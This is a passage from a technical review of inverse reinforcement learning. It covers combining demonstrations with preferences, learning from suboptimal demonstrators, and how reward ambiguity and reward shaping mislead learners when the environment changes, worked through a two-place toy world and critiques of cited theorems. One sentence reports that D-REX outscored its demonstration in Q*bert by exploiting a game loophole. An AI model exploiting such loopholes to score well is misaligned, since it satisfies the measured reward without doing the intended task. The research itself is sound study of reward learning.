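Another approach turns demonstrations into comparisons. In Rank-Game (Sikchi et al., 2023), one player finds the best policy for the current reward and the other adjusts the reward to fit a set of rankings. These rankings can put the demonstrator above the current policy and also include ordinary preferences. Kim, Zhang and colleagues note that the second player minimises a ranking loss and doesn't need a particular model of human choice.

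The two-place world shows how this leads to a policy-optimality constraint. The learner starts with the reward (0.5, 0, 0, 0), for which the best policy stays at A. Ranking the demonstrator above that policy gives the A inequality. The reward (0, 1, 0, 0) satisfies this inequality, but its best policy shuttles, and ranking the demonstrator above shuttling gives the B inequality. After two rounds, the learner has the whole demonstration test. In a large problem, it would rank the demonstrator above only the rival policies that its planning found, without listing the rest.

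LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, likewise ranks demonstrations above the agent's own attempts, but uses a probabilistic model similar to Bradley-Terry. The 2025 experiments compared it with the usual sequence of inverse reinforcement learning followed by preference training. The table gives the final true reward on four simulated tasks, using the best setting for each version of the sequence. Runs with both demonstrations and preferences had half as many of each as the runs with only one type.

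| Task | LEOPARD: preferences | LEOPARD: demonstrations | LEOPARD: both | Sequence: first stage only | Sequence: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 | 5,020 | 5,650 | 1,790 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 580 | 670 | 849 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −34 | −140 | −159 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 3,000 | 2,630 | 1,780 | −766 |

On every task, the full sequence did worse than its first stage trained alone on all the demonstrations. This fits the warning that preference training can erase what was learned from demonstrations, although a weak second stage or the sequence's smaller share of demonstrations could also explain it. LEOPARD had no comparable drop, but its results with both sources were within two standard errors of those with demonstrations alone on all four tasks. The evidence for training on all the data at once is therefore stronger than the evidence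 that both sources are needed.

The comparison has other limits, since all the feedback was simulated and LEOPARD received rankings of the demonstrations, which the sequence could not use. The Cliff Walking averages also exclude unstable runs, which made up two of 16 for LEOPARD with both sources and seven of 16 for the full sequence at the setting shown.

### When the sources disagree

In the work described so far, the demonstrator and the judge want the same thing. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The options are \$1 for nine hours, \$2 for five, \$6 for two and \$9 for one. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually chosen cheap ones.

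Suppose her reward falls by a fixed amount per dollar and another per hour. The shortest flight is best only if an hour matters to her at least as much as \$3, and the cheapest only if an hour matters no more than 25 cents. Unless she prefers higher prices or longer flights, only the zero reward satisfies both conditions, and requiring a strict margin rules that out too. Giving dollars and hours equal weight leads the assistant to book the \$2 flight, which neither source supports.

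A weighted likelihood results in the same kind of compromise. Li and colleagues show that for a single choice among fixed options, fitting both datasets together averages the policies learned from each alone, with weights that depend on the amount of data. If demonstrators choose X over Y in 90 of 100 demonstrations, while judges prefer Y in 90 of 100 comparisons, the jointly fitted policy chooses X half the time. With 1,000 comparisons in the same proportions, it chooses X 17% of the time. The usual sequence adds the two estimated rewards without regard to the amount of data behind them, so the resulting policy chooses X half the time in both cases.

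Averaging is sensible if the two sources are noisy measurements of the same preferences. A few careless answers then shift the result slightly instead of leaving the learner with no reward function, and the larger dataset rightly counts for more. But if one source is systematically wrong, more data from it makes the result worse. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also warns that training one reward model on both an imitation loss and a preference loss may pull it in conflicting directions.

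An empty intersection, where no reward satisfies all the constraints, is harder to overlook. It means that at least one assumption is false. Perhaps the demonstrator made larger mistakes than the tolerance allows, or the judge misread a clip. Linear programming can also help find the conflict, because an infeasible linear program always has a weighted combination of constraints that produces a contradiction. The user can inspect those constraints and the data behind them.

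Loosening the tolerances until the set is no longer empty gives the program a solution but doesn't remove the conflict. As earlier examples showed, a looser tolerance also admits scaled-down rewards that favour a different plan from the demonstrator's. Kim, Zhang and colleagues, however, treat an empty set mainly as a sign that the tolerances are too small.

A non-empty set also doesn't mean that the assumptions are right. In the previous section, the answers from the judge who answered by regret excluded the true reward (0.5, −1, 1, 0), but (0, 0, 1, 0) still satisfied every constraint. Likelihood methods can also detect some conflicts if the user fits each source separately and compares the results with the joint fit. In the example with 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons, the separate fits have a log-likelihood 74 higher than the joint fit, a gap far too large to be due to chance.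 With either approach, it makes sense to check for conflict before combining the data.

Once a conflict is clear, the learner can keep a broad distribution over rewards instead of choosing one source or compromising between them, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose. Their method simulates behaviour that is good for one source's reward or the other's, mixes the two in random proportions, and infers a reward from each mixture. They prove that following any reward in this distribution does no worse, under the true reward, than following the worse of the two original rewards. In a simulated kitchen where one reward favours cake and the other avocado toast, the desired behaviour is to make dough, which both recipes need, and then stop until the preference is clearer. The method usually did this, but sometimes it did nothing.

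## Learning from demonstrators who are not optimal

For many tasks, nobody can demonstrate optimal behaviour. People who steer a robot by remote control differ in skill, and each may be good at a different part of the task. A learning algorithm can still use their recordings, given a rough estimate of how far each person falls short of optimal. It applies the optimality constraint with a separate tolerance $\epsilon$ for each person.

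Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues develop this idea for the case where every demonstrator is imperfect. Their method did well in two simulated tests. But bounds above zero rule out much less than the theorems suggest, and part of the method's success must come from the rule that picks one reward from the set.

### Adding worse demonstrators to an optimal one

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with an easier problem, in which the learner observes one optimal expert and several worse ones, such as a racing team's professional driver and its test drivers. For each worse expert, the learner is given an upper limit $\xi$ on how much less return that expert gets than the optimal expert from any starting state.

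The return a demonstrator loses is the discounted sum of the slacks on the actions they take, so each limit on this loss is a set of linear constraints on the slacks. A worse demonstrator adds information only by taking actions that the expert avoids, and a smaller limit on the loss adds more information.

In the two-place world, suppose the expert goes to B and stays there, while a second person always stays where they are. The second person loses a return of 4 under (0.5, 0, 1, 0) and 9 under (0, 0, 1, 0). If the learner knows the loss is at most 5, it can discard (0, 0, 1, 0). Among rewards of the form $(x, 0, 1, 0)$, the expert's behavior alone allows any $x$ up to 0.9, and the second person's behavior raises the minimum to 0.4. All the remaining rewards lead to the same plan on the bad road, staying at A.

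This works only because the example requires the reward for staying at B to be 1. Halving (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 0.5, 0) would reduce the loss to 4.5, which is within the limit.

The learner also has to estimate the additional constraints. Poiani and colleagues prove that, even with a simulator, estimating the smaller set is never easier in the worst case than estimating the set for the expert alone. It can be much harder if the worse demonstrators rarely take some actions. In a forest-management problem with 10 states, they calculated how large each slack could be and found much lower limits for many actions. They computed $\xi$ from the true reward, which a real learner would not have.

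### Intersecting the sets

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues drop the optimal expert. Demonstrator $k$ has an occupancy measure $d^k$ and a declared bound $\epsilon^k$. The learner keeps every reward $r$ for which some $v$ satisfies the usual value constraints and

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)v(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d^k(s,a) \le \epsilon^k \quad \text{for every } k.$$

The rewards must be non-negative and sum to one. All the demonstrators share the same $v$ because the best achievable return depends only on the reward and the environment. Each additional demonstrator therefore adds only one inequality to the linear program.

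Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. It makes the set strictly smaller exactly when some reward still in it gives the new demonstrator a shortfall above the declared bound. Checking this condition is hard in general, so Theorem 3.5 gives a simpler one that is sufficient but not necessary. Let $Z$ be the set of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let $\alpha$ be the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside it. The set shrinks if

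$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}.$$

The proof constructs a reward that equals $1/|Z|$ on every pair in $Z$ and zero elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward because they never leave $Z$. The new demonstrator falls short of optimal by $\alpha/|Z|$, so a lower bound excludes the reward.

In the two-place world, the usual demonstrator visits two pairs. A second demonstrator who stays at A spends all their time outside those pairs, so the theorem guarantees that a bound below 0.5 for the second demonstrator will shrink the set. The exact condition is weaker. If the usual demonstrator's bound is zero, any bound below 0.9 for the second is enough, because (0, 0, 1, 0) is in the set and gives the second demonstrator a shortfall of 0.9.

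### Two routes to recovery

A smaller set of rewards is useful if the behaviour that is optimal under the true reward, with occupancy measure $d^*$, is nearly optimal under every reward left in the set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues measure the remaining error as the most that $d^*$ falls short of optimal under any of those rewards. They assume throughout that the declared bounds are correct, so the true reward is in the set.

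Theorem 3.6 covers demonstrators who are close to optimal. For any weighted average $d$ of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, with the same average $\epsilon$ of their bounds, the error is at most

$$\sum_{s,a}|d(s,a)-d^*(s,a)| + \epsilon.$$

The average behaviour falls short by at most the average bound, because shortfall is linear in the occupancy measure. Replacing the average behaviour with the optimal one changes the return per step by at most the distance between them, since no reward exceeds 1. (Half the distance would do, because both sets of shares sum to one.)

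For example, the erratic demonstrator makes the unusual choice 10% of the time. The true reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.33, 0, 0.67, 0) when scaled to sum to one, and the demonstrator's shortfall under this scaled reward is 0.108. With a declared bound of 0.11, the theorem limits the error to 0.45.

Theorem 3.7 is meant for demonstrators who are all far from optimal but cover different parts of the task. It guarantees an error of at most $\delta$ if, for every reward $\tilde r$ that gives $d^*$ a larger shortfall than $\delta$, there are a demonstrator $k$ and a reference reward $r'$ with three properties:

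- $d^*$ is optimal under $r'$.
- Under $r'$, demonstrator $k$'s shortfall is between $\epsilon^k-\delta$ and $\epsilon^k$, so the bound is nearly tight.
- $d^*$ leads demonstrator $k$ by more under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

Under $\tilde r$, the demonstrator's shortfall equals the shortfall of $d^*$ plus the amount by which $d^*$ outperforms the demonstrator. The first term is more than $\delta$ and the second is more than $\epsilon^k - \delta$, so the demonstrator's shortfall exceeds $\epsilon^k$ and $\tilde r$ is excluded.

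The proof is valid, but its conditions are very hard to meet. The optimal policy gets zero reward under a reward function that is positive only for an action it never takes. It therefore cannot outperform any demonstrator under that function, and the third property fails for all of them. The theorem can apply only if $\delta$ is at least the largest share of time that any policy could spend on such an action. In the two-place world, that share is 1 for staying at A, so $\delta$ would have to be at least 1, which is the largest possible error.

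Coverage helps in a simpler way. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest ratio of the demonstrators' average share to the optimal policy's share, over all the pairs the optimal policy visits. The average behaviour is a mixture that contains the optimal behaviour with weight $\lambda$, so its shortfall is at least $\lambda$ times that of $d^*$. The error is therefore at most $\epsilon/\lambda$. For the erratic demonstrator, $\lambda$ is 0.81 and the limit is 0.14, well below 0.45. But the limit is small only when the bounds are small compared with the coverage.

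### What positive bounds cannot rule out

A constant reward, such as the zero reward, makes every behaviour optimal, so it belongs to every set. Its measured error is also zero, because $d^*$ has no shortfall under it.

Constant rewards also make it possible to get around the bounds. Mixing any reward with a constant one reduces every shortfall by the same proportion without changing which behaviour is best, so a mixture with enough of the constant satisfies any bounds above zero. The table shows this for the person who always stays at A, with a declared bound of 0.3.

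| Reward (A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-return) | Shortfall | Within the bound? | Plan on the bad road |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0, 0.67, 0) | 0.27 | Yes | Stay at A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0.90 | No | Keep trying to reach B |
| (0.17, 0.17, 0.50, 0.17) | 0.30 | Yes | Keep trying to reach B |

The last reward is a weighted average of (0, 0, 1, 0), with weight one third, and a constant reward, with weight two thirds. Requiring rewards to sum to one prevents the learner from shrinking them towards zero, but not towards a constant.

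If every declared bound is above zero, then every plan that is optimal under some reward is also optimal under a reward in the set. The error can't fall below the smallest bound unless that bound exceeds the largest share of time any policy could spend on an action the optimal policy avoids. Otherwise, we can mix a constant with a reward for such an action so that the shortfall of $d^*$ equals the smallest bound. No demonstrator can have a larger shortfall than $d^*$ under this mixture, so the mixture stays in the set. Small errors therefore require at least one demonstrator with a small bound, however well the others cover the task.

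The bounds still limit how strongly a reward can favour a bad plan. They matter in practice when the learner also looks for a reward that separates good behaviour from bad, which steers it away from constant rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues look for such a reward by maximising how much better the demonstrators score, on average, than a poor baseline policy.

### Learning from rankings

Ranking demonstrations directly rules out constant rewards. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX cuts the demonstrations into clips, labels clips from better demonstrations as preferred to clips from worse ones, and fits a neural-network reward to these labels with the Bradley-Terry formula. It doesn't require even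 the best demonstration to be nearly optimal, so a policy trained on the learned reward can outperform all the demonstrations.

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration scored 32, but it scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235. In a simulated hopping task, it tolerated about 15% wrong pairwise rankings. When paid workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, 63% to 88% of their pairwise labels were correct, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

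*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes D-REX, which needs no human rankings. D-REX clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random action to the clone, and ranks the noisier runs lower. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in Q\*bert it did so by exploiting a known loophole in the game. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks, and that D-REX treats all demonstrators as equally skilled.

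Brown, Goo and Niekum also give a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator. If the learned reward is wrong by at most $e$ in any state, the condition is that the demonstrator's return falls short of the optimum by more than $2e/(1-\gamma)$ plus a term for imperfect planning. With a discount factor of 0.95, the first term is $40e$. The condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, and meeting it does not guarantee optimal behaviour.

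### Why other methods can keep a constant error

The earlier result about Bradley-Terry fits to rankings is one half of Proposition 3.9 in the 2026 paper. The other half is that the error of maximum entropy can also remain large when the error of the feasible set becomes arbitrarily small under Theorem 3.6. The proof gives one example for each method.

An example with one state and two actions, of which $a_1$ is best, shows how maximum entropy can fail with suboptimal demonstrators. A good demonstrator, with a suboptimality bound of 0.01, takes $a_1$ 99% of the time, and several bad ones, with a bound of 1, always take $a_2$. A bound of 1 excludes no rewards, so the feasible set depends only on the good demonstrator, and $a_2$ can be worth at most about 0.01 more than $a_1$. Maximum entropy instead fits one reward to everyone's choices. If the fit uses the same noise level for everyone, three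 bad demonstrators are enough for it to give all the reward to $a_2$. It takes more of them to outweigh the good one if the fit uses a higher noise level for the bad ones.

This version fixes the noise levels in advance, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) estimates how biased and noisy each demonstrator is, which the proposition doesn't cover. Still, if three people out of four always choose $a_2$, we can't tell from their choices alone that the fourth is the expert. The feasible set works here because the declared bounds supply that information.

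The ranking example is less convincing. A good demonstrator takes $a_1$, two mediocre ones nearly always take $a_2$, and a bad one takes $a_3$. The data rank the good and mediocre demonstrators above the bad one but do not compare the good one with the mediocre ones. The fit then gives all the reward to $a_2$. T-REX normally uses every pair in a ranking, and adding the two missing comparisons moves all the reward to $a_1$. The feasible set, by contrast, starts with a declared bound of zero for the good demonstrator, which already implies that $a_1$ is optimal.

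### The grid with portals

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid where the goal is to reach one corner. Twenty portals provide shortcuts, each leading from one square to another. Demonstrators use the portals they know and otherwise walk the best route. In one version, the first demonstrator knows one portal, the second two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knows all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knows one different portal. The learner had 100 recordings of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table shows the shortfall of the policy that is optimal under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

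| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result for demonstrators who each knew one portal is more impressive, because the learner combined the knowledge of 20 people who each missed 19 short cuts. Maximum entropy hardly improved. It treats mistakes as random slips that are rarer when they lose more reward, but these demonstrators always walk past a portal they don't know. This fits a more general result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), that a very mild error in the assumed model of behaviour can cause a very large error in the reward.

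Theorem 3.7 cannot explain the improvement, although Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues attribute it to the theorem. The optimal policy never stands still in an ordinary square in the middle of the grid, but another policy could spend about 60% of its discounted time standing still there. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee an error below about 0.6.

Theorem 3.5 doesn't apply either if the rewards sum to one, as they do in the paper's theory. Runs start in random squares, so even one demonstrator visits at least 399 state-action pairs. Even if everything the next demonstrator does is new, the theorem then requires a bound below 1/399, about 0.0025, but every demonstrator had a declared bound of 0.1. The paper's experimental details do not give a separate reward scale for the grid. If each reward could be as high as 1, the bound would only have to be below $\alpha$. Using a portal once contributes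 at most 0.05 to $\alpha$, so new routes towards the portal would have to contribute the rest for $\alpha$ to exceed 0.1. The set may still have shrunk, since the exact condition for shrinking is weaker than the theorem's.

With every bound at 0.1, some reward in the set always gives the optimal policy a shortfall of at least 0.1. The learned rewards gave smaller shortfalls, 0.043 and 0.002, so the selection rule must have contributed. This rule also changes as demonstrators join, because it uses their average behaviour. An experiment that kept the rule but removed the bounds would show how much the bounds add.

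### Arithmetic with tools

The second test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. Each task was an arithmetic question that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Five simulated demonstrators each knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The researchers trained the model to score answers, then checked how often it scored the correct answer higher than an answer with a single wrong tool name.

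The feasible-set method's win rate averaged 0.702, rising from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum entropy averaged 0.323. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues compare this with 0.5 for a constant reward, but 0.5 is what random scores would get. A constant reward would score zero because they count only strict wins.

The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it also trained on a known bad answer to each question, in which "unknown" replaced every tool. Maximum entropy had no such examples. For most tool calls, four of the five demonstrators write "unknown", so learning that "unknown" is bad could explain much of the difference. The test also measures only how the model scores answers it is given, not whether training on those scores would produce better answers.

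### Where the bounds come from

Somebody has to supply the bounds. Poiani and colleagues derive some from what is known about a demonstrator, for rewards between 0 and 1. For example, a person who plans optimally with a discount factor $\gamma'$ instead of $\gamma$ loses a return of at most

$$\frac{2|\gamma-\gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 1.8 for a demonstrator who uses a discount factor of 0.89. For one who uses 0.8, the bound is uninformative because it equals 10, the largest possible loss.

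They also give a formula for a demonstrator whose action probabilities in any state differ from the expert's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. It gives an upper limit of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ on the loss, but the actual loss can be larger. On the bad road, with the reward (0, 0, 1, 0), suppose someone at B returns to A by mistake 1% of the time. Then $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the formula gives 0.2, but the person loses 0.86 because getting back to B takes so long. Dividing by $(1-\gamma)^2$ instead gives a safe limit of 2.

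As the erratic demonstrator showed, a bound that is too low excludes the true reward. If the bound is above zero, a mixture of the true reward and enough of the constant reward stays in the set. But a low bound can still change the learner's plan. Suppose the true reward is (0, 0, 1, 0) and the person who stays at A has a declared bound of 0.3 instead of 0.9. The learner then discards the true reward and may choose (0.33, 0, 0.67, 0), which makes it stay at A on the bad road when it should keep trying to reach B.

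When the bounds are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching the constraint violations and the performance on validation data. The violations are a poor guide, because a constant reward satisfies every bound, so the set of rewards that satisfy the bounds is never empty, however wrong they are. To detect wrong bounds, the user needs separate evidence about which behaviour is better, such as a few reliable comparisons between demonstrators.

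## What stays ambiguous, and how one reward is chosen

More data shrink the set of candidate rewards, but some ambiguity remains even when the data are unlimited and people behave exactly as the learner assumes. Skalse and colleagues worked out what that ambiguity is. Most of it is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment where the data came from. It becomes a problem when the environment changes, and a learner that must report one reward then needs a rule for choosing it. The usual rules lead to different choices even in the two-place world.

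### What unlimited data leave open

Four kinds of change to the rewards can go undetected: multiplying every reward by the same positive number, adding the same number to every reward, potential shaping, and changing rewards off the demonstrated path. When runs never end, adding a constant is a case of potential shaping. In the two-place world, for example, adding 1 to every reward is the same as shaping with $\eta = 10$ in both places.

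The table applies the results of Skalse and colleagues to rewards that depend on the state and action. It leaves out unreachable states, whose rewards are irrelevant and usually undetermined.

| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Recordings of an exactly optimal demonstrator | Scale, shaping, and rewards off the path, as long as leaving the path does not pay |
| Recordings of an entropy-regularised demonstrator with a known noise level | Shaping |
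| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length from any starting point | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | Scale, and more in some environments |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete runs | Scale, the same shaping as for noisy runs, and possibly more |

Noisy judges reveal more than perfect ones because how often they give each answer shows how large a difference is. Perfect judges don't provide this information, so they could not settle the earlier gamble. The advantage depends on knowing the exact form of the noise and asking every question many times. It also requires some unusual questions, such as whether a single step is better than an empty clip, because comparing clips of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward.

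Skalse and colleagues' result for optimal demonstrators also relies on the strong assumption that the demonstrator takes every optimal action with positive probability. Any action never taken in a visited state must then be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward. Real demonstrators often settle on one of several equally good actions, and then the zero reward and other degenerate rewards stay in the set.

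Skalse and colleagues find that, within a single environment, most data sources leave similar ambiguity about the reward, so combining them helps less than one might hope. They suggest collecting data in several environments instead.

### When shaping does harm

Shaping is safe as long as nothing changes. Skalse and colleagues write the potential with the opposite sign from the one used so far, so the agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. If B has a potential of 10 and A has a potential of 0, shaping the reward (0.5, 0, 1, 0) adds 9 for going to B, subtracts 1 for staying at B, and subtracts 10 for returning to A, which gives (0.5, 9, 0, −10).

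Under both rewards, the demonstrator's return is 9, staying at A earns 5, and shuttling earns 0. No demonstration on the good road can distinguish the two rewards, whether the demonstrator is perfect or entropy-regularised.

On the bad road, where an attempt to go succeeds with probability 0.01, the shaped reward still gives 9 for every attempt. Under this reward, the return is about 83 for trying and 5 for staying at A, so a planner keeps trying. The true return of that policy is 0.83. The 9 credited the value of being at B before arrival, which was appropriate only while attempts to reach B succeeded.

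If the reward depends on the outcome, so that the agent receives the 9 only if it arrives, shaping is harmless on any road as long as the discount factor stays the same. But the reward then needs a value for trying to go and remaining at A, which never happens on the good road. Data from that road are consistent with 100 for a failed attempt, or with −100. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the reward can depend on the next state, then wherever an action's outcomes have changed, its expected reward in the new environment can be anything, even for a learner who knows the true Q-function in the old environment.

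A stronger assumption about the reward can remove the problem. If the reward depends only on the current state, shaping in the two-place world can only add a constant. But that assumption would be wrong here, because under (0.5, 0, 1, 0) the reward at A depends on whether the agent stays or leaves.

A comparison can separate the two rewards if the clips end in different places. "Stay at A, stay at A" totals 0.95 under both rewards, while "go to B, stay at B" totals 0.9 under the original reward and 9 under the shaped one. A Bradley-Terry judge therefore picks the second clip 49% of the time under the original reward and more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped one. Clips with the same endpoints were the best way to exclude degenerate rewards, but they can't separate these two, because "go, stay" beats "stay, go" by 0.4 under both.

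This works only if people judge clips by total reward. Shaping doesn't change regret, so someone who judges by regret picks "go, stay" 68% of the time whichever reward is right.

### Demonstrations in more than one environment

The most direct remedy is to watch the demonstrator somewhere else. On the good road, shaping changes the four rewards by

$$(0.1\,\eta_A,\ \ \eta_A - 0.9\,\eta_B,\ \ 0.1\,\eta_B,\ \ \eta_B - 0.9\,\eta_A).$$

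On the bad road, the second entry becomes $0.109\,\eta_A - 0.009\,\eta_B$, and the others stay the same. A change is undetectable on both roads only if the two versions agree, which requires $\eta_A = \eta_B$. Unlimited recordings of an entropy-regularised demonstrator on both roads therefore determine the reward up to an added constant.

An exactly optimal demonstrator reveals less about the reward. Seeing them stay at A on the bad road rules out the shaped reward. Among rewards of the form $(x, 0, 1, 0)$, this observation also raises the minimum $x$ to 0.083, while the good road sets the maximum at 0.9.

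Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) constructs two environments to show this. A reward taught in the first works in both, but teaching in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. A test on 200 random layouts confirmed that the remaining ambiguity depends on the layout.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which environments to request demonstrations in. It first goes through a fixed list of environments in turn until its estimate of the reward is roughly right. After that, it picks the environment whose optimal behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

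After $n$ rounds, the largest loss in any environment on the list is of order $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the length of the list, although the bound on the first phase does. In experiments, the method learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known noise level. If the expert departs from this model, the guarantee has an additional error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

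### The largest gap over a poor baseline

Often no second environment is available, and the learner has to pick a reward from whatever set it has. An arbitrary pick may be degenerate. Kim, Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the reward under which the expert beats a poor baseline policy by the largest margin:

$$\max_r\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(d_E(s,a) - d_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big) \quad \text{over the feasible set}.$$

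They suggest random actions as the baseline, since these are unlikely to be optimal unless all actions are about equally good. The problem is still a linear program. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues apply the rule to the average of several demonstrators. For a language model, they propose using the model from before the extra training as the baseline.

If some reward in the set separates the expert from the baseline, the rule excludes every reward under which the two tie, including the zero reward. The expert may still tie with other policies under the chosen reward. The table shows what the rule selects in the two-place world when the learner knows the exact feasible set and rewards lie between −1 and 1.

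| Baseline | Selected reward (A-stay, A-go, B-stay, B-return) | Plan on the bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at A for ever | (−1, 1, 1, any) | Keep trying to reach B |
| Random actions | (−1, −1, 1, −1) | Keep trying to reach B |
| Shuttle between A and B | (any up to 0.8, −1, 1, −1) | Stay at A if the first number is above −0.83 |

With the first baseline, the solver may return (−1, 1, 1, 1), which makes shuttling as good as the demonstrator's behavior. With the last baseline, the rule doesn't determine a number that the plan depends on, so the plan depends on how the solver breaks ties.

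The chosen reward also depends on how rewards are scaled. If they must be non-negative and sum to one, as in the 2026 paper, the rule puts all the reward on the pair where the demonstrator's visits most exceed the baseline's. With any of the three baselines, the rule then selects (0, 0, 1, 0), which also makes it right to keep trying.

These extreme values are typical. The objective is linear, so the rule lowers the reward of anything the baseline does more often than the demonstrator until it reaches a constraint, even if the baseline was right to do it. The random baseline goes to B more often than the demonstrator needs to, so A-go gets the lowest possible reward even though the demonstrator chose it. A competent baseline, such as a language model that is already good at most of the task, could make this worse. In their other 2025 paper, on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli call maximising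 a margin a heuristic, justified mainly when the goal is to imitate the expert in the same environment.

### A positive margin on unseen actions

An action the expert never takes can tie with the expert's choice if its slack is zero. To discourage such ties, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require a slack of at least some $\delta > 0$ on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. They prove that under any reward that satisfies this, a policy's shortfall is at least

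$$\delta \times (\text{its share of time on unvisited pairs}) - (\text{the smallest declared bound}).$$

The second term is zero when the demonstrator is optimal. In the two-place world, a margin of 0.1 then makes staying at A at least 0.1 per step worse than settling at B, which rules out every degenerate reward. The same margin guarantees nothing when the smallest bound is 0.1, as in the grid with portals.

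A large margin can also exclude the true reward. Scaled to sum to one, (0.5, 0, 1, 0) has a slack of 0.27 on A-stay, so a margin of 0.3 rules it out. A margin of 0.8 leaves only those rewards of the form $(x, 0, 1, 0)$ with $x$ below 0.06, and under all of these it is optimal to keep trying on the bad road. Using a margin this way treats an action's absence from the recordings as evidence that the action is bad in itself, although the demonstrator may only have had a better option.

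Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also consider direct information about how much one demonstrator outperforms another. Suppose the first demonstrator outperforms the second by at least 0.1, and the second outperforms the third by at least 0.2. Adding both as linear constraints ensures that the best and worst policies differ by at least 0.3 under every remaining reward. This excludes constant rewards without assuming anything about unseen actions, but it does not ensure that the right policy is the best one under the remaining rewards.

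### The average of the set

Choosing the average reward makes sense if the learner gives each reward in the set a weight and wants the policy with the smallest average loss. The loss under a reward $r$ is the best possible return minus the policy's return. The best possible return does not depend on the policy chosen, and the policy's return is linear in $r$, so minimising the average loss is the same as planning with the average reward. This holds even in a new environment or with extra constraints. The average point of a set is called its centroid.

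The weights are hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli prove that even the natural choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, can favour some policies over others. In the two-place world, if the four rewards are drawn at random from that range, going to B and staying there is best about 34% of the time, and so is going to A and staying there. Shuttling is best 29% of the time. Staying wherever one happens to be is best only 3% of the time, because it requires A and B to be almost equally good.

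Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by bounding the optimal values and advantages instead of the rewards. For exactly optimal demonstrators, they also scale the bound on the values so that every deterministic policy has a feasible region of the same volume. In the average reward, the shaping part is zero because the values are as likely to be positive as negative, and the average slack is the same for every action the expert avoids. After rescaling, the average reward in each visited state is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the other actions. In states missing from the recordings, their algorithm gives every action a reward of $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of actions.

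For entropy-regularised experts, the average is the logarithm of the expert's policy, $\log \pi(a|s)$. For the erratic demonstrator, this is the earlier reward (−2.3, −0.1, −0.1, −2.3).

Estimating these averages doesn't require knowing where any action leads. For the demonstrator who never slips, the theorem guarantees the exact average with 95% probability from four recordings of at least two steps. A noisy expert requires more recordings because the learner must estimate probabilities. For the erratic demonstrator, the corresponding guarantee, with an error of at most 0.1, requires about 530,000 long recordings.

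If the assumed model of the expert is right, planning with the average reward in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. On the bad road, the average reward is (0, 1, 1, 0), which gives 1 for every attempt to go, so the planner keeps attempting to go, as a copy of the demonstrator would.

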